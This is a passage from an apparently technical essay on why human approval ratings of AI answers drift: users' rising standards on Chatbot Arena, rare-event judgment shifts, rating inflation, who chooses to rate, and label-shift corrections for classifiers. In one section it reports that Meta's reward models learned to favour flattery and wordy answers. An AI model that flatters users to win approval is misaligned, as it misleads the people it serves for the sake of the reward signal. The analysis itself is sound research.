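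Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Using only the first recorded vote from each identifier, the researchers found that people became 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers with each later month of arrival. By August 2024, a first vote on the same pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023. If the identifiers correctly distinguish new voters, these people can't have acquired their standard from earlier votes on the site.

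People may have learned to expect more by using other assistants. In a late 2025 survey, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) found that 82 per cent of the 170 active users with complete answers had used at least two AI models in the previous six months, and more than half had used three or more. The sample came largely from technology forums, so it is weak evidence about the general public, but people who visit a website to compare AI models may well resemble the respondents.

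The standard seems to move slowly. Voters were not harsher just after seeing a strong model, as they would have been if a strong answer made the next one look worse. Each additional 100 rating points for the better model in the previous comparison was associated with a change of −0.11 points in the next "both are bad" rate, with a standard error of 0.09. Arena chose the models, so voters could not have arranged these encounters. The result fits the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge each new case against a reference point built from long experience.

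### Harder prompts and other explanations

Fixed models still receive new prompts, so the items on Arena changed. If people began to ask harder questions, the change would be covariate shift. The models would fail more often, and voters would reject more answers without raising their standard.

Chen and colleagues controlled for each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags describing its difficulty. This reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The trend was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single exchange, and it was positive in each of the seven most common languages.

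A company might also change how it runs a nominally fixed model, for example by giving it a new system prompt. Such changes would often alter the length of its answers. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked had a stable answer length, so such changes might explain some of the trend. But the trend also appeared in pairs of those eight, and in models with published weights.

The trend was smaller in some of these groups, partly because their voters rejected fewer answers to begin with. A given rise in the standard produces a smaller rise in rejections when rejections are rare. The last column of this table roughly corrects for this by converting each trend into a rise in the standard, assuming that the perceived quality of the better answer follows a normal distribution.

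| Votes included | Average "both are bad" | Rise per month | Implied rise in the standard, in standard deviations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 points | 0.07 |
| Easy, single-exchange English prompts | 14.7% | 1.30 points | 0.06 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 13.0% | 1.41 points | 0.07 |
| Models with published weights | 23.2% | 2.12 points | 0.07 |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 points | 0.06 |
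| Pairs judged over at least six months | 12.4% | 1.10 points | 0.05 |

The groups differ much less on this scale. Most of the results could be explained if the judges' standard rose by the same 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations a month for every group, whereas changes in how companies ran their models would probably have affected some groups far more than others.

Arena's developers also changed the code of the voting page 56 times, and eleven of those changes were major. The trend stayed positive between changes, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the researchers divided the period. The jumps at the major changes were no larger on average than those at arbitrary dates.

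The rise in "both are bad" votes was also significant for seventeen of the eighteen models with the most votes, and monthly changes in the votes on other models predicted most of it. A separate decline in each model is therefore unlikely, but harder prompts could still explain the rise, since they would affect all the models together.

The main gap in the evidence is still the prompts. The public log has no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical questions and answers. They calculated that hidden prompt features as influential as the recorded ones would remove the trend only if the two sets together explained about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded features alone. That seems unlikely, but experienced users could well have learned to find weaknesses that the difficulty tags don't capture.

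The study has other limits. Arena's voters chose to take part, and their standards may rise faster or more slowly than those of ordinary users. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, so members of a household can share one, and one person can have several. The log does not record which other AI systems each voter had used. The average quality of the models on Arena rose at a nearly constant rate, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. They also could not tell a higher standard from closer scrutiny, for the reason given earlier, and they call a voter pickier in either case.

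### A treadmill across the whole site

The models on Arena improved greatly during the study. A model drawn from the comparisons of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. In August 2024, 80 per cent of model appearances were by models rated higher than any available in May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4 per cent in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last.

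We can use these figures to roughly split the change between items and judges, as we did earlier. On unchanged pairs, the rate of "both are bad" votes was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. Across the whole site it was only 1.2 points higher, so better models must have lowered it by about 17 points. The two effects nearly cancel, as they do in the steady state of the treadmill model.

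The match is partly luck. The last month had the highest rate, and in other months the rate fell as low as 13.8 per cent. Traffic also rose suddenly from 7 August, when "both are bad" votes jumped. Excluding that week reduces the trend on unchanged pairs from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month. The data therefore support the claim that rising standards hid most of the improvement, but not the claim that the approval rate had settled at a fixed value.

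### Expectations set before use

Describing a model to people before they use it can also change how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to do three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a page that gave a model's name, release year and ability scores. A third of the participants read about the model they would actually use, another third about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest about a weaker one.

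Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. They then made an image, wrote a message to an employer and invented funny acronyms. Afterwards the gap had narrowed, but the people with inflated expectations still gave higher ratings, even though they had, on average, used weaker models.

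An AI judge's scores for the quality of the work rose with the model's real ability but did not differ significantly between the descriptions. But the descriptions did affect how people worked. On the acronym task, those who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's own wording.

People's opinions of the model changed in line with whether it had met their expectations and how much their confidence in working with it had grown. The quality of what they produced did not predict these changes, but errors in the quality scores could have hidden a weak link. The AI judge that gave the scores agreed only modestly with human raters, though no less than the human raters agreed with one another.

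This complicates the threshold model. People who had read a flattering description gave higher ratings, but they would have given lower ones if praise only raised the acceptance standard. Praise seems to have also raised the perceived quality of the answers, and by more than it raised the standard, at least within one session. Disappointment then reversed part of the increase in ratings. Morabito and colleagues did not follow the participants over weeks, so it is unclear which effect would be larger in the long run.

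If a company trains on approval, a launch campaign could therefore cause concept shift by itself. Ratings might rise in the first days because of the publicity and then fall as users found out what the model could do. However, participants in this experiment rated the model as a whole, and ratings of individual answers may depend less on its reputation. Publicity about a particular model can't easily explain the drift on Arena, where voters did not know which models they were judging.

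### When bad answers become rare

A standard can also shift when the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, with colours between purple and blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. The others, who saw a constant mix, did not change their judgments.

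The effect persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked participants to be consistent and paid them for it. It also appeared when blue dots became rarer suddenly. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in judgments closer to approval. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants decided which of 240 research proposals to allow. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

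Training a model on approval creates these conditions, because it removes the answers that users most dislike. If the effect carries over, users will start to count milder faults as bad, and the disapproval rate will fall by less than the answers have improved. The experiments lasted a single session and used simple scales, so they show that judgments can shift but not how far they would shift over months of use.

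One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it as a combination of two comparisons. People consider where a case lies between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and also what share of recent cases lie below it. In symbols, the judged badness of a case x is

J(x) = w · (x − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w) · F(x),

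where F(x) is the share of recent cases below x, and w is the weight on the range.

Suppose that answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in badness, that w = 0.5, and that people call an answer bad when J exceeds 0.5. The boundary is then at 5, and people call half the answers bad. After an update, 90 per cent of answers are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and only 10 per cent lie above 5. An answer at 4 used to be worse than 40 per cent of the others but is now worse than 72 per cent, so its J rises from 0.40 to 0.56 and people call it bad. The boundary moves down to 3.6. Disapproval therefore drops from 50 to 36 per cent, whereas it would have dropped to 10 per cent if the boundary had stayed at 5.

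The theory also predicts that the effect would weaken if the rare bad answers were more extreme. If they reached 20 instead of 10, an answer at 4 would look mild by comparison, and the boundary would move back up to 4.3. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study in which Levari extended the range of the rare category in this way and found that the effect shrank or disappeared. This suggests that people may have been placing each case on a scale they rebuilt from recent examples, without changing their concept of "blue" or "bad".

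Other theories fit the basic effect too. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that replicated the shift in colour judgments, and both range-frequency theory and a rival model could predict its size and timing. The 2022 result is better evidence for range-frequency theory because it came from testing a change that should remove the effect if the theory is right.

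### Feedback can reverse the shift

Airport screeners and other people who search for rare targets often show the opposite pattern, missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can affect which pattern occurs. They repeated the dot task with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 per cent. Participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they received no feedback, but fewer when they learned after each answer whether it was right.

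Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how often they say "blue", and try to keep that rate up. People with feedback can see their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when blue dots are rare, so they become more cautious about saying "blue".

However, the widening without feedback may not be robust. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment with images of skin lesions. When disease was rare, people with feedback became more cautious about diagnosing it, as expected. People without feedback became less cautious, but the change was not statistically significant.

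Users who rate chat replies normally receive no feedback on their ratings, and for many replies there is no correct rating to report. They are more like the people whose idea of "blue" widened. Programmers who are offered code suggestions get some feedback. When a test fails, they may discover that they accepted a faulty suggestion, but they rarely learn that one they rejected would have worked. They therefore see few of the false alarms that made Lyu's participants more cautious, and it is hard to predict which way their standard would move.

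### Ratings that inflate

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. Some of this rise could reflect better service, so the researchers used detailed records from one marketplace to separate greater satisfaction from lower standards. An earlier version of the work, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise to lower standards.

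Filippas and colleagues argue that average scores rise because raters do not want to harm the person they rate, so they feel pressure to leave a score above the average. As the average rises, a score that used to look good starts to look poor. Suppose the average is 4.5 out of 5 and a buyer thinks a freelancer did an ordinary job. A score of 4.5 would be accurate, but the buyer gives 4.7 to avoid harming the freelancer. If many buyers do the same, the average approaches 4.7, and the next buyer has to give an even higher score to be kind.

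One marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback that stayed private, and raters were candid. When the marketplace suddenly made that feedback public, the scores began to inflate. The publicity is the more plausible cause, since the work itself is unlikely to have improved so suddenly.

This kind of inflation is concept shift even if raters' private opinions stay the same, because raters report the same opinion differently. A reward model trained on the labels would learn to predict the inflated reports.

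The direction of the drift therefore depends partly on how a bad rating could affect the person who gives it. A buyer who criticises a freelancer in public may damage that person's income and sour a working relationship. An Arena voter who rejects two anonymous models harms nobody they know, so their standard can rise freely as they gain experience with better models. Thumbs ratings in a chat product, like Arena votes, are private and directed at software. If the standard behind them drifts while models are improving, it is more likely to rise than to fall.

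The direction also depends on the trend in quality. In the treadmill model, if answers got worse by 0.05 each period instead of better, the standard would fall with them and approval would settle at 31 per cent. Levari's experiment with increasingly common blue dots also suggests that people who see more bad answers become more tolerant of borderline ones. A product in slow decline could therefore keep a steady, though lower, approval rate because its users had come to expect less.

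## When different people rate, or rate different things

The recorded approval rate can change even if the assistant gives the same answers and every user judges them as before. A company sees only the ratings that users submit, so the rate also depends on who rates and what they were using the assistant for.

### Opinions and recorded ratings

Write e(z) for the response propensity on item z, the chance that a user leaves any rating, and a(z) for the probability that someone who rates the item approves of it. The probability that the company records an approval is the product of the two:

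e(z) · a(z).

Suppose 2 per cent of users rate the reply they receive, and 60 per cent of those raters approve. The company then records approval from 1.2 per cent of users, disapproval from 0.8 per cent, and nothing from the other 98 per cent. The true approval rate could be anywhere from 1.2 per cent, if all the silent users disliked the reply, to 99.2 per cent, if they all liked it. Any estimate between these limits depends on an assumption about the users who left no rating.

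A company can drop the cases that users didn't rate, which gives an approval rate of 60 per cent here, or record them as zeros, as Meta did with hearts, which gives 1.2 per cent. If a larger button makes everyone twice as likely to rate, the first rate stays at 60 per cent and the second doubles to 2.4 per cent.

A zero of this kind does not mean that the user disapproved. Positive and unlabelled learning deals with such data, in which some positive cases are labelled and the rest are a mix of positives and negatives. Elkan and Noto (2008) proved the field's best-known result in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Applied to hearts, it assumes that dissatisfied users never leave one and that satisfied users leave one with the same probability, c, whatever the item. The probability of a heart is then c · η(z), because a user has to approve of the item and then click.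 A model that predicts hearts accurately therefore ranks the items correctly, and dividing its predictions by c gives the approval function, η(z).

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the model's predictions over labelled examples held out of training. In a simulation with a true value of 0.2, they got 0.193 from only 20 such examples. The method assumes that a labelled example could not have been negative. That is reasonable for their main application, finding proteins that belong in a specialised database, but not for replies, because users disagree about them. Suppose that half of all items have an approval probability of 80 per cent and half have 40 per cent, and that c is 1 per cent. Hearts then appear on 0.6 per cent of items. The average prediction for items with hearts is 0.67 per cent, which the method takes as its estimate of c, so it puts the approval base rate at 90 per cent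 instead of 60.

### When the propensity depends on the item

The assumption of a single c often fails too. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled cases may be the more obviously positive ones. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of a sponsored search advertisement, whose position on the page affects whether people click it.

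Meta found a similar problem with the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the final, concrete answer. A model that learned to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

If satisfied users click more often on some responses than on others, the recorded approval rates can put two responses in the wrong order. Suppose that 80 per cent of users approve of a clarifying question and 60 per cent approve of an immediate long answer. If satisfied users click on 0.2 per cent of the questions and 1 per cent of the answers, the recorded rates are 0.16 and 0.6 per cent. The less popular response gets almost four times as many approvals, and dividing both rates by the same c would not restore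 the order.

### Rare signals and common signals

When silence counts as zero and the propensity of satisfied users changes by the same factor for every item, the recorded probabilities change by that factor as well. If the factor is k and the old probability is h, the log-odds change by

ln k + ln[(1 − h)/(1 − k·h)].

The second term is close to zero when both h and k·h are small. The table shows the effect of halving the propensity, where ln k is −0.69.

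| Recorded approval before | Recorded approval after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | −0.69 |
| 1% | 0.5% | −0.70 |
| 10% | 5% | −0.75 |
| 30% | 15% | −0.89 |
| 60% | 30% | −1.25 |
| 90% | 45% | −2.40 |

Hearts appeared on about 0.1 per cent of replies in Meta's experiment, and for a signal this rare, adding one constant to every log-odds reproduces the change almost perfectly. A single constant would not work for a common signal. Nie and colleagues also tried using whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, which most users may do in many products. At a rate of 60 per cent, the change in log-odds is nearly twice as large as for a rare signal, so items with different rates need different corrections.

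When the silent cases are excluded, by contrast, the odds of approval are proportional to e_1/e_0, the ratio of satisfied users' propensity to rate to dissatisfied users'. If this ratio is the same for all items, a change in it adds the same constant to the log-odds at every level. In the earlier example of the hidden thumbs-down button, the ratio rose from 1/3 to 1/2, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds.

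### Who uses the buttons

Explicit ratings are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated only about 200 turns, which was 0.6 per cent of all turns and came from about 2 per cent of conversations. If 60 per cent of 200 independent ratings are positive, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 67 per cent, so a real drift of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

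*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that 1 to 3 per cent of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that they often hold extreme opinions. The paper did not measure either claim itself. If both are right, an update that turns mediocre replies into decent ones might hardly affect the ratings, because few people with moderate opinions leave any.

*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about the feedback buttons. In 78 answers about why people had not used them, the reasons included not knowing about the option (27), lacking time or interest (21), and being unsure how to use it (7). Only one answer came from a dissatisfied user who doubted that feedback would do any good. These answers suggest that page design strongly affects who rates.

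The survey can't show how common it is for users to give feedback. In *Have you submitted feedback about ChatGPT?*, an online post that appears to recruit for the same survey, the researcher asked for people who had already given feedback. The few respondents who hadn't may also differ from the much larger group of ordinary users who never give any.

### A change in the mix

Suppose an assistant has two uses. Users approve of its role-play 30 per cent of the time and of the images it makes 10 per cent of the time.

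| | Role-play | Image requests | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in both periods | 30% | 10% | – |
| Share of ratings before | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Share of ratings after | 20% | 80% | 14% |

Total approval has fallen by 6 points, although neither use has become less popular with the people who rate it.

The table shows shares of ratings, which can change for two reasons. People may have started to ask for more images. The fall is then covariate shift, the approval rate across all traffic is 14 per cent, and a reward model that was accurate for both uses needs no correction. Alternatively, traffic may still be evenly split, but people who request images have become four times as likely to rate them, perhaps because a new pop-up asks them to. In that case only the sample of ratings has changed, and the approval rate across all traffic is still 20 per cent.

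The mix of people can change in the same way. Suppose that 70 per cent of long-standing users and 50 per cent of newcomers approve of an answer. If newcomers grow from 20 to 60 per cent of users, approval falls from 66 to 58 per cent. The approval function averages over everyone who receives an item, so this counts as concept shift even though nobody has changed their mind. Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, where later newcomers were harsher from their first vote. A company that records how long each person has used the product can estimate a separate approval function for each group, and would then find that neither had changed.

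### Shortcuts in Meta's user signals

Differences between uses also affect what a reward model learns. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions to a reply, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and "love", and found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict the labels fairly well by identifying the use instead of judging the quality of the reply.

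The two-use example shows how misleading this can be. With an even mix of the two uses, a model given only the use can pick the approved reply from a random pair of one approved and one disapproved reply 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, because three-quarters of the approved replies are role-play. But when both replies answer the same request, the model does no better than chance.

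A shortcut that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt, so it does not change the best policy. However, it makes the reward model look accurate while providing little useful signal for training. The harm is greater when the policy can choose the kind of response. Meta's characters could add an image to a conversation on their own, and this feature contributed to a rise in user engagement. If images tend to get fewer approvals, as in the example, a reward model with this shortcut would discourage them even where users wanted them.

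Nie and colleagues describe two other biases in the same signals. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the models rewarded flattery. This resembles the rise of "bye" in Meta's experiment with hearts. The models also relied too much on the mood of the user's earlier messages, which is weak evidence about the latest reply. The paper reports no measurements of any of these biases, so it is evidence that they occurred in one large product but not of how strong they were.

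Meta responded by keeping these models out of reinforcement learning. It used only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, as extra scores for ranking several candidate replies before training on the best.

Meta had a related problem with its main reward model, which learned from annotators' comparisons. When the company selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, assuming these were the hardest, it got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Longer conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty. Meta switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score, a measure that isn't affected by a constant difference in scores between uses.

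### Reactions to ChatGPT over time

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public series on user satisfaction. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 classified each interaction as good, bad or unknown, based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what the user wrote next. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by the following summer. Excluding the unknown cases, the share of good interactions rose from about 75 to at least 80 per cent.

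Better answers are one possible reason, but the mix of topics also changed. In the year to mid-2025, writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of messages, while requests for information rose from 14 to 24 per cent. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 per cent, and multimedia, which includes making images, rose from 2 to just over 7 per cent. The ratio of good to bad interactions varied widely by topic. It was above 7 for self-expression, such as chitchat and role-play, but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia.

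By a rough calculation that assumes users show their reactions equally often in every topic, the decline of technical help would have raised the share of good interactions by less than half a percentage point, and the growth of multimedia would have lowered it by about three-quarters of a point, so these two changes don't explain the rise. A shift from requests for work to requests for information or advice might explain some of it, because the latter had a better ratio in both users' direct feedback and the classifications.

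Following the same people over time would not remove this effect. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues found that this was mainly because existing users changed what they used it for, and less because new users joined.

The measure is also uncertain. A user who gets a good answer and leaves shows no reaction, so the series depends partly on how likely users are to react. OpenAI has not published the classifier's prompt. The researchers checked the classifier against human judgments of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog review of the paper, the check used 149 conversations, and the human annotators' agreement on interaction quality had a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures how far agreement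 rises from chance level (0) towards perfect agreement (1). If the annotators would agree on half of the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means that they agreed on about 57 per cent.

A trend can still be informative when agreement on single messages is poor. Errors at a constant rate would normally make a trend look smaller and would not create one. But if error rates differ between topics, a change in the mix of topics could create a false trend.

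### Plentiful complaints

Another study of conversations with OpenAI's models, however, found more dissatisfaction than satisfaction. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 conversations from WildChat that GPT-4 had checked for both, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. About 12 per cent of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5 per cent contained satisfaction. Satisfaction made up only 30 per cent of the two combined, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in ChatGPT.

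The two studies differ in their users, their classifiers and whether they count messages or whole conversations, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. The level of such a measure therefore means little by itself. A company that changed its classifier partway through a series of measurements could easily mistake the resulting shift for a drift in approval.

Wang and colleagues treat the surplus of complaints as useful training data. When a user complains about a reply, their method shows the complaint to the current model, has it write a new reply, and trains it to prefer the new one. With about 4,000 examples, two rounds of this raised a small model's score on a benchmark of real user requests from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method, which trained the model to prefer replies that users liked, lowered the score to 37.9. The two methods also differed in which replies the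 model itself had written, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using complaints rather than praise.

Comparing two replies to the same request has an advantage when the mix is changing, because a model can't tell the replies apart by detecting the use. But the method assumes the new reply is better even though no user has approved it, and it learns only from people who complain.

### What a provider can measure

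The mix of uses is the easiest part to measure, because the company has all the traffic and can classify a random sample of it. It can then calculate the approval rate for each use and combine the rates with fixed weights. In the role-play example, equal weights give an approval rate of 20 per cent in both periods. Meta does something similar when it selects training data, adjusting the sample to match its traffic or a chosen target by use, language and length of conversation. It also limits any one character to 3 per cent of the conversations.

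The overall response propensity is the number of ratings divided by the number of responses. A company can calculate it for each use, each version of the page and each group of users. A sudden change in it on the day of a redesign is a strong sign that the sample of raters has changed.

Estimating separately how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating is much harder, because the company does not know what silent users thought. It could ask a random sample of users for ratings. Because they are chosen at random, these users should have the same opinions on average as everyone else. If the approval rate among their ratings differs from the usual one, the likely cause is that different people are answering, unless the request itself affects their mood.

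A high response rate matters more here than a large sample. The width of the range of possible true rates equals the share of people who don't answer. If 2 per cent answer, the range is 98 percentage points wide however many ratings the company collects, and if 80 per cent answer, it is 20 points wide. Reading users' next messages is cheaper and covers more conversations, about 67 per cent of them in Cider Chat, but it misses people who ask one question and leave.

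## Prior shift and how classifiers are corrected for it

Once a company knows that its approval rate has changed, it could keep the old reward model and add the same constant to every item's log-odds. This is a standard correction for classifiers in medicine and image recognition. It needs no retraining and is exact under prior shift.

That change is prior shift, also known as label shift, in which the share of each class changes while the items within each class keep the same distribution. The usual example is an epidemic, in which more people are ill but the illness has the same symptoms as before. Statisticians call the share of a class its prior because it is the probability of the class before anyone looks at the symptoms.

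Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In August, 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and the model flags about that percentage. By January, it flags 5 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

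Lipton and colleagues associate prior shift with problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift is a better fit for problems where the features cause the label.

### Deriving the correction

Suppose that 80 per cent of ill people cough and 30 per cent of healthy people do. An epidemic raises the share of ill people from 20 to 60 per cent. Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

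| | Before | During the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a cough | 160 | 480 |
| Healthy, with a cough | 240 | 120 |
| Ill, no cough | 40 | 120 |
| Healthy, no cough | 560 | 280 |
| Chance that a person with a cough is ill | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that a person without a cough is ill | 6.7% | 30% |

A classifier trained before the epidemic predicts 40 and 6.7 per cent, and both figures are now too low. Bayes' rule shows how to repair them. If b is the share of people who are ill, the odds that a person with symptoms z is ill are

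[b/(1 − b)] · [P(z | ill)/P(z | healthy)].

The ratio on the right compares how common the symptoms are among ill and healthy people. For a cough it is 0.8/0.3, and prior shift does not alter it. When the share of ill people changes from b_0 to b_1, everyone's odds are therefore multiplied by the same number. On the log-odds scale, where s_0(z) is the old score, this means adding a constant:

s_1(z) = s_0(z) + ln(b_1/(1 − b_1)) − ln(b_0/(1 − b_0)).

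The constant is the new prior log-odds minus the old. The prior odds rise from 1/4 to 3/2, a factor of 6, so the constant is ln 6, or about 1.79. The odds for a person with a cough rise from 2/3 to 4, or a probability of 80 per cent. For a person without one, they rise from 1/14 to 3/7, or 30 per cent. Both probabilities match the table exactly.

The same rule works for any number of classes. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker multiply each class's predicted probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

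### Meta's extra hearts

Researchers sometimes create a prior shift on purpose. A case-control study may recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, although few people in the population are ill. Similarly, Han and colleagues at Meta raised the share of replies with hearts from 0.1 per cent in live traffic to 10 per cent in the million examples used to train their reward model. If they drew at random from the replies with hearts and from those without, the training data differ from live traffic only by a prior shift.

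The constant that undoes it is ln(0.001/0.999) − ln(0.1/0.9) = −4.71, which divides all the odds by 111.

| Raw score | Corrected probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

Han and colleagues report no such correction. Their baseline policy's average score was 2.2 per cent, about 22 times the live heart rate. They say the model's calibration curves looked reasonable, but they don't say what share of the test conversations had hearts. At the live rate, only about five of the 5,000 test conversations would have had a heart, too few to draw a curve, so the test set probably contained extra hearts as well. A model can be well calibrated on such a set and still predict far too many hearts on live traffic.

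Their main measure of accuracy, the chance that a random reply with a heart scores higher than a random reply without one, was 85 per cent. It would not have revealed the problem either, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

The later rise in the heart rate, from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent, is tiny by comparison. It amounts to 0.25 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a corrected probability from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent. Because the rise came from changes in what the policy wrote, it is no reason to add 0.25 to the scores.

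### Estimating the new share by expectation-maximisation

The formula requires the new share, b_1. A company that gets a label for every item can find it by counting, but a hospital may have thousands of new X-rays and no confirmed diagnoses yet. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate the share from the classifier's predictions alone.

If we knew the new share, we could correct every prediction. If we had the corrected predictions, their average would give us the new share. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) alternates between the two:

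1. Take the share in the training data as the initial guess.
2. Correct the prediction for every new item as if the guess were right.
3. Average the corrected predictions, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the epidemic, 60 per cent of people have a cough. The algorithm starts from the old share of 20 per cent:

| Round | Guess | Prediction with a cough | Prediction without | Average |
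|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 49.2% | 9.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 57.1% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 39.3% | 63.3% | 15.6% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 44.2% | 67.9% | 18.5% | 48.1% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 77.4% | 26.9% | 57.2% |
| 20 | 59.8% | 79.9% | 29.8% | 59.8% |

While the guess is too low, more people cough than we would expect from it, so the average is higher than the guess. The two are equal only at 60 per cent. The guess approaches that figure slowly in this example because a cough is weak evidence of illness. In an experiment with 20 measurements per case, Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds.

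Each round raises the likelihood of the new data or leaves it unchanged, but the authors warned that the algorithm might stop at a local peak. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) later proved that the likelihood is concave, so any peak is the highest one.

Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers from two classes and tested them on other mixes. When the true share of one class was 10 per cent, EM put it at 14.7 per cent on average. Correcting the predictions with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, close to the 94.0 per cent that the true share would have given. On three medical data sets the share fell from 50 to 20 per cent:

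| Data set | Estimated share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The researchers produced these shifts by leaving out cases from one class, so the prior-shift assumption was true by construction. The results show that the algorithm works when the assumption holds, but they don't measure how often it holds in practice.

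When the class mix had not changed, correction lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0 to 86.9 per cent. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first running a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the new data are under the old mix and under the estimated one. In ten runs at each mix, the test was significant every time the mix had changed and never when it had not.

### The confusion-matrix method

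An older approach uses only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose it flags everyone with a cough. Its true-positive rate, the share of ill people it flags, is 0.8, and its false-positive rate, the share of healthy people it flags, is 0.3. Under prior shift both rates stay the same, so when the share of ill people is b, the classifier flags

0.8b + 0.3(1 − b)

of all people. If it flags 60 per cent, then b = (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. The two rates come from old labelled data, and the flagged share comes from new data without labels. With more classes, the rates form a table called a confusion matrix, and the calculation becomes a set of linear equations.

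Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true share as the data grow, even for a biased or badly calibrated classifier, provided that the equations have a unique solution. With two classes, this requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to differ. The method divides by the difference between them, so a smaller difference magnifies errors more. In the example, an error of 2 points in the flagged share becomes an error of 4 points in b. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.50, the same error would become 40 points.

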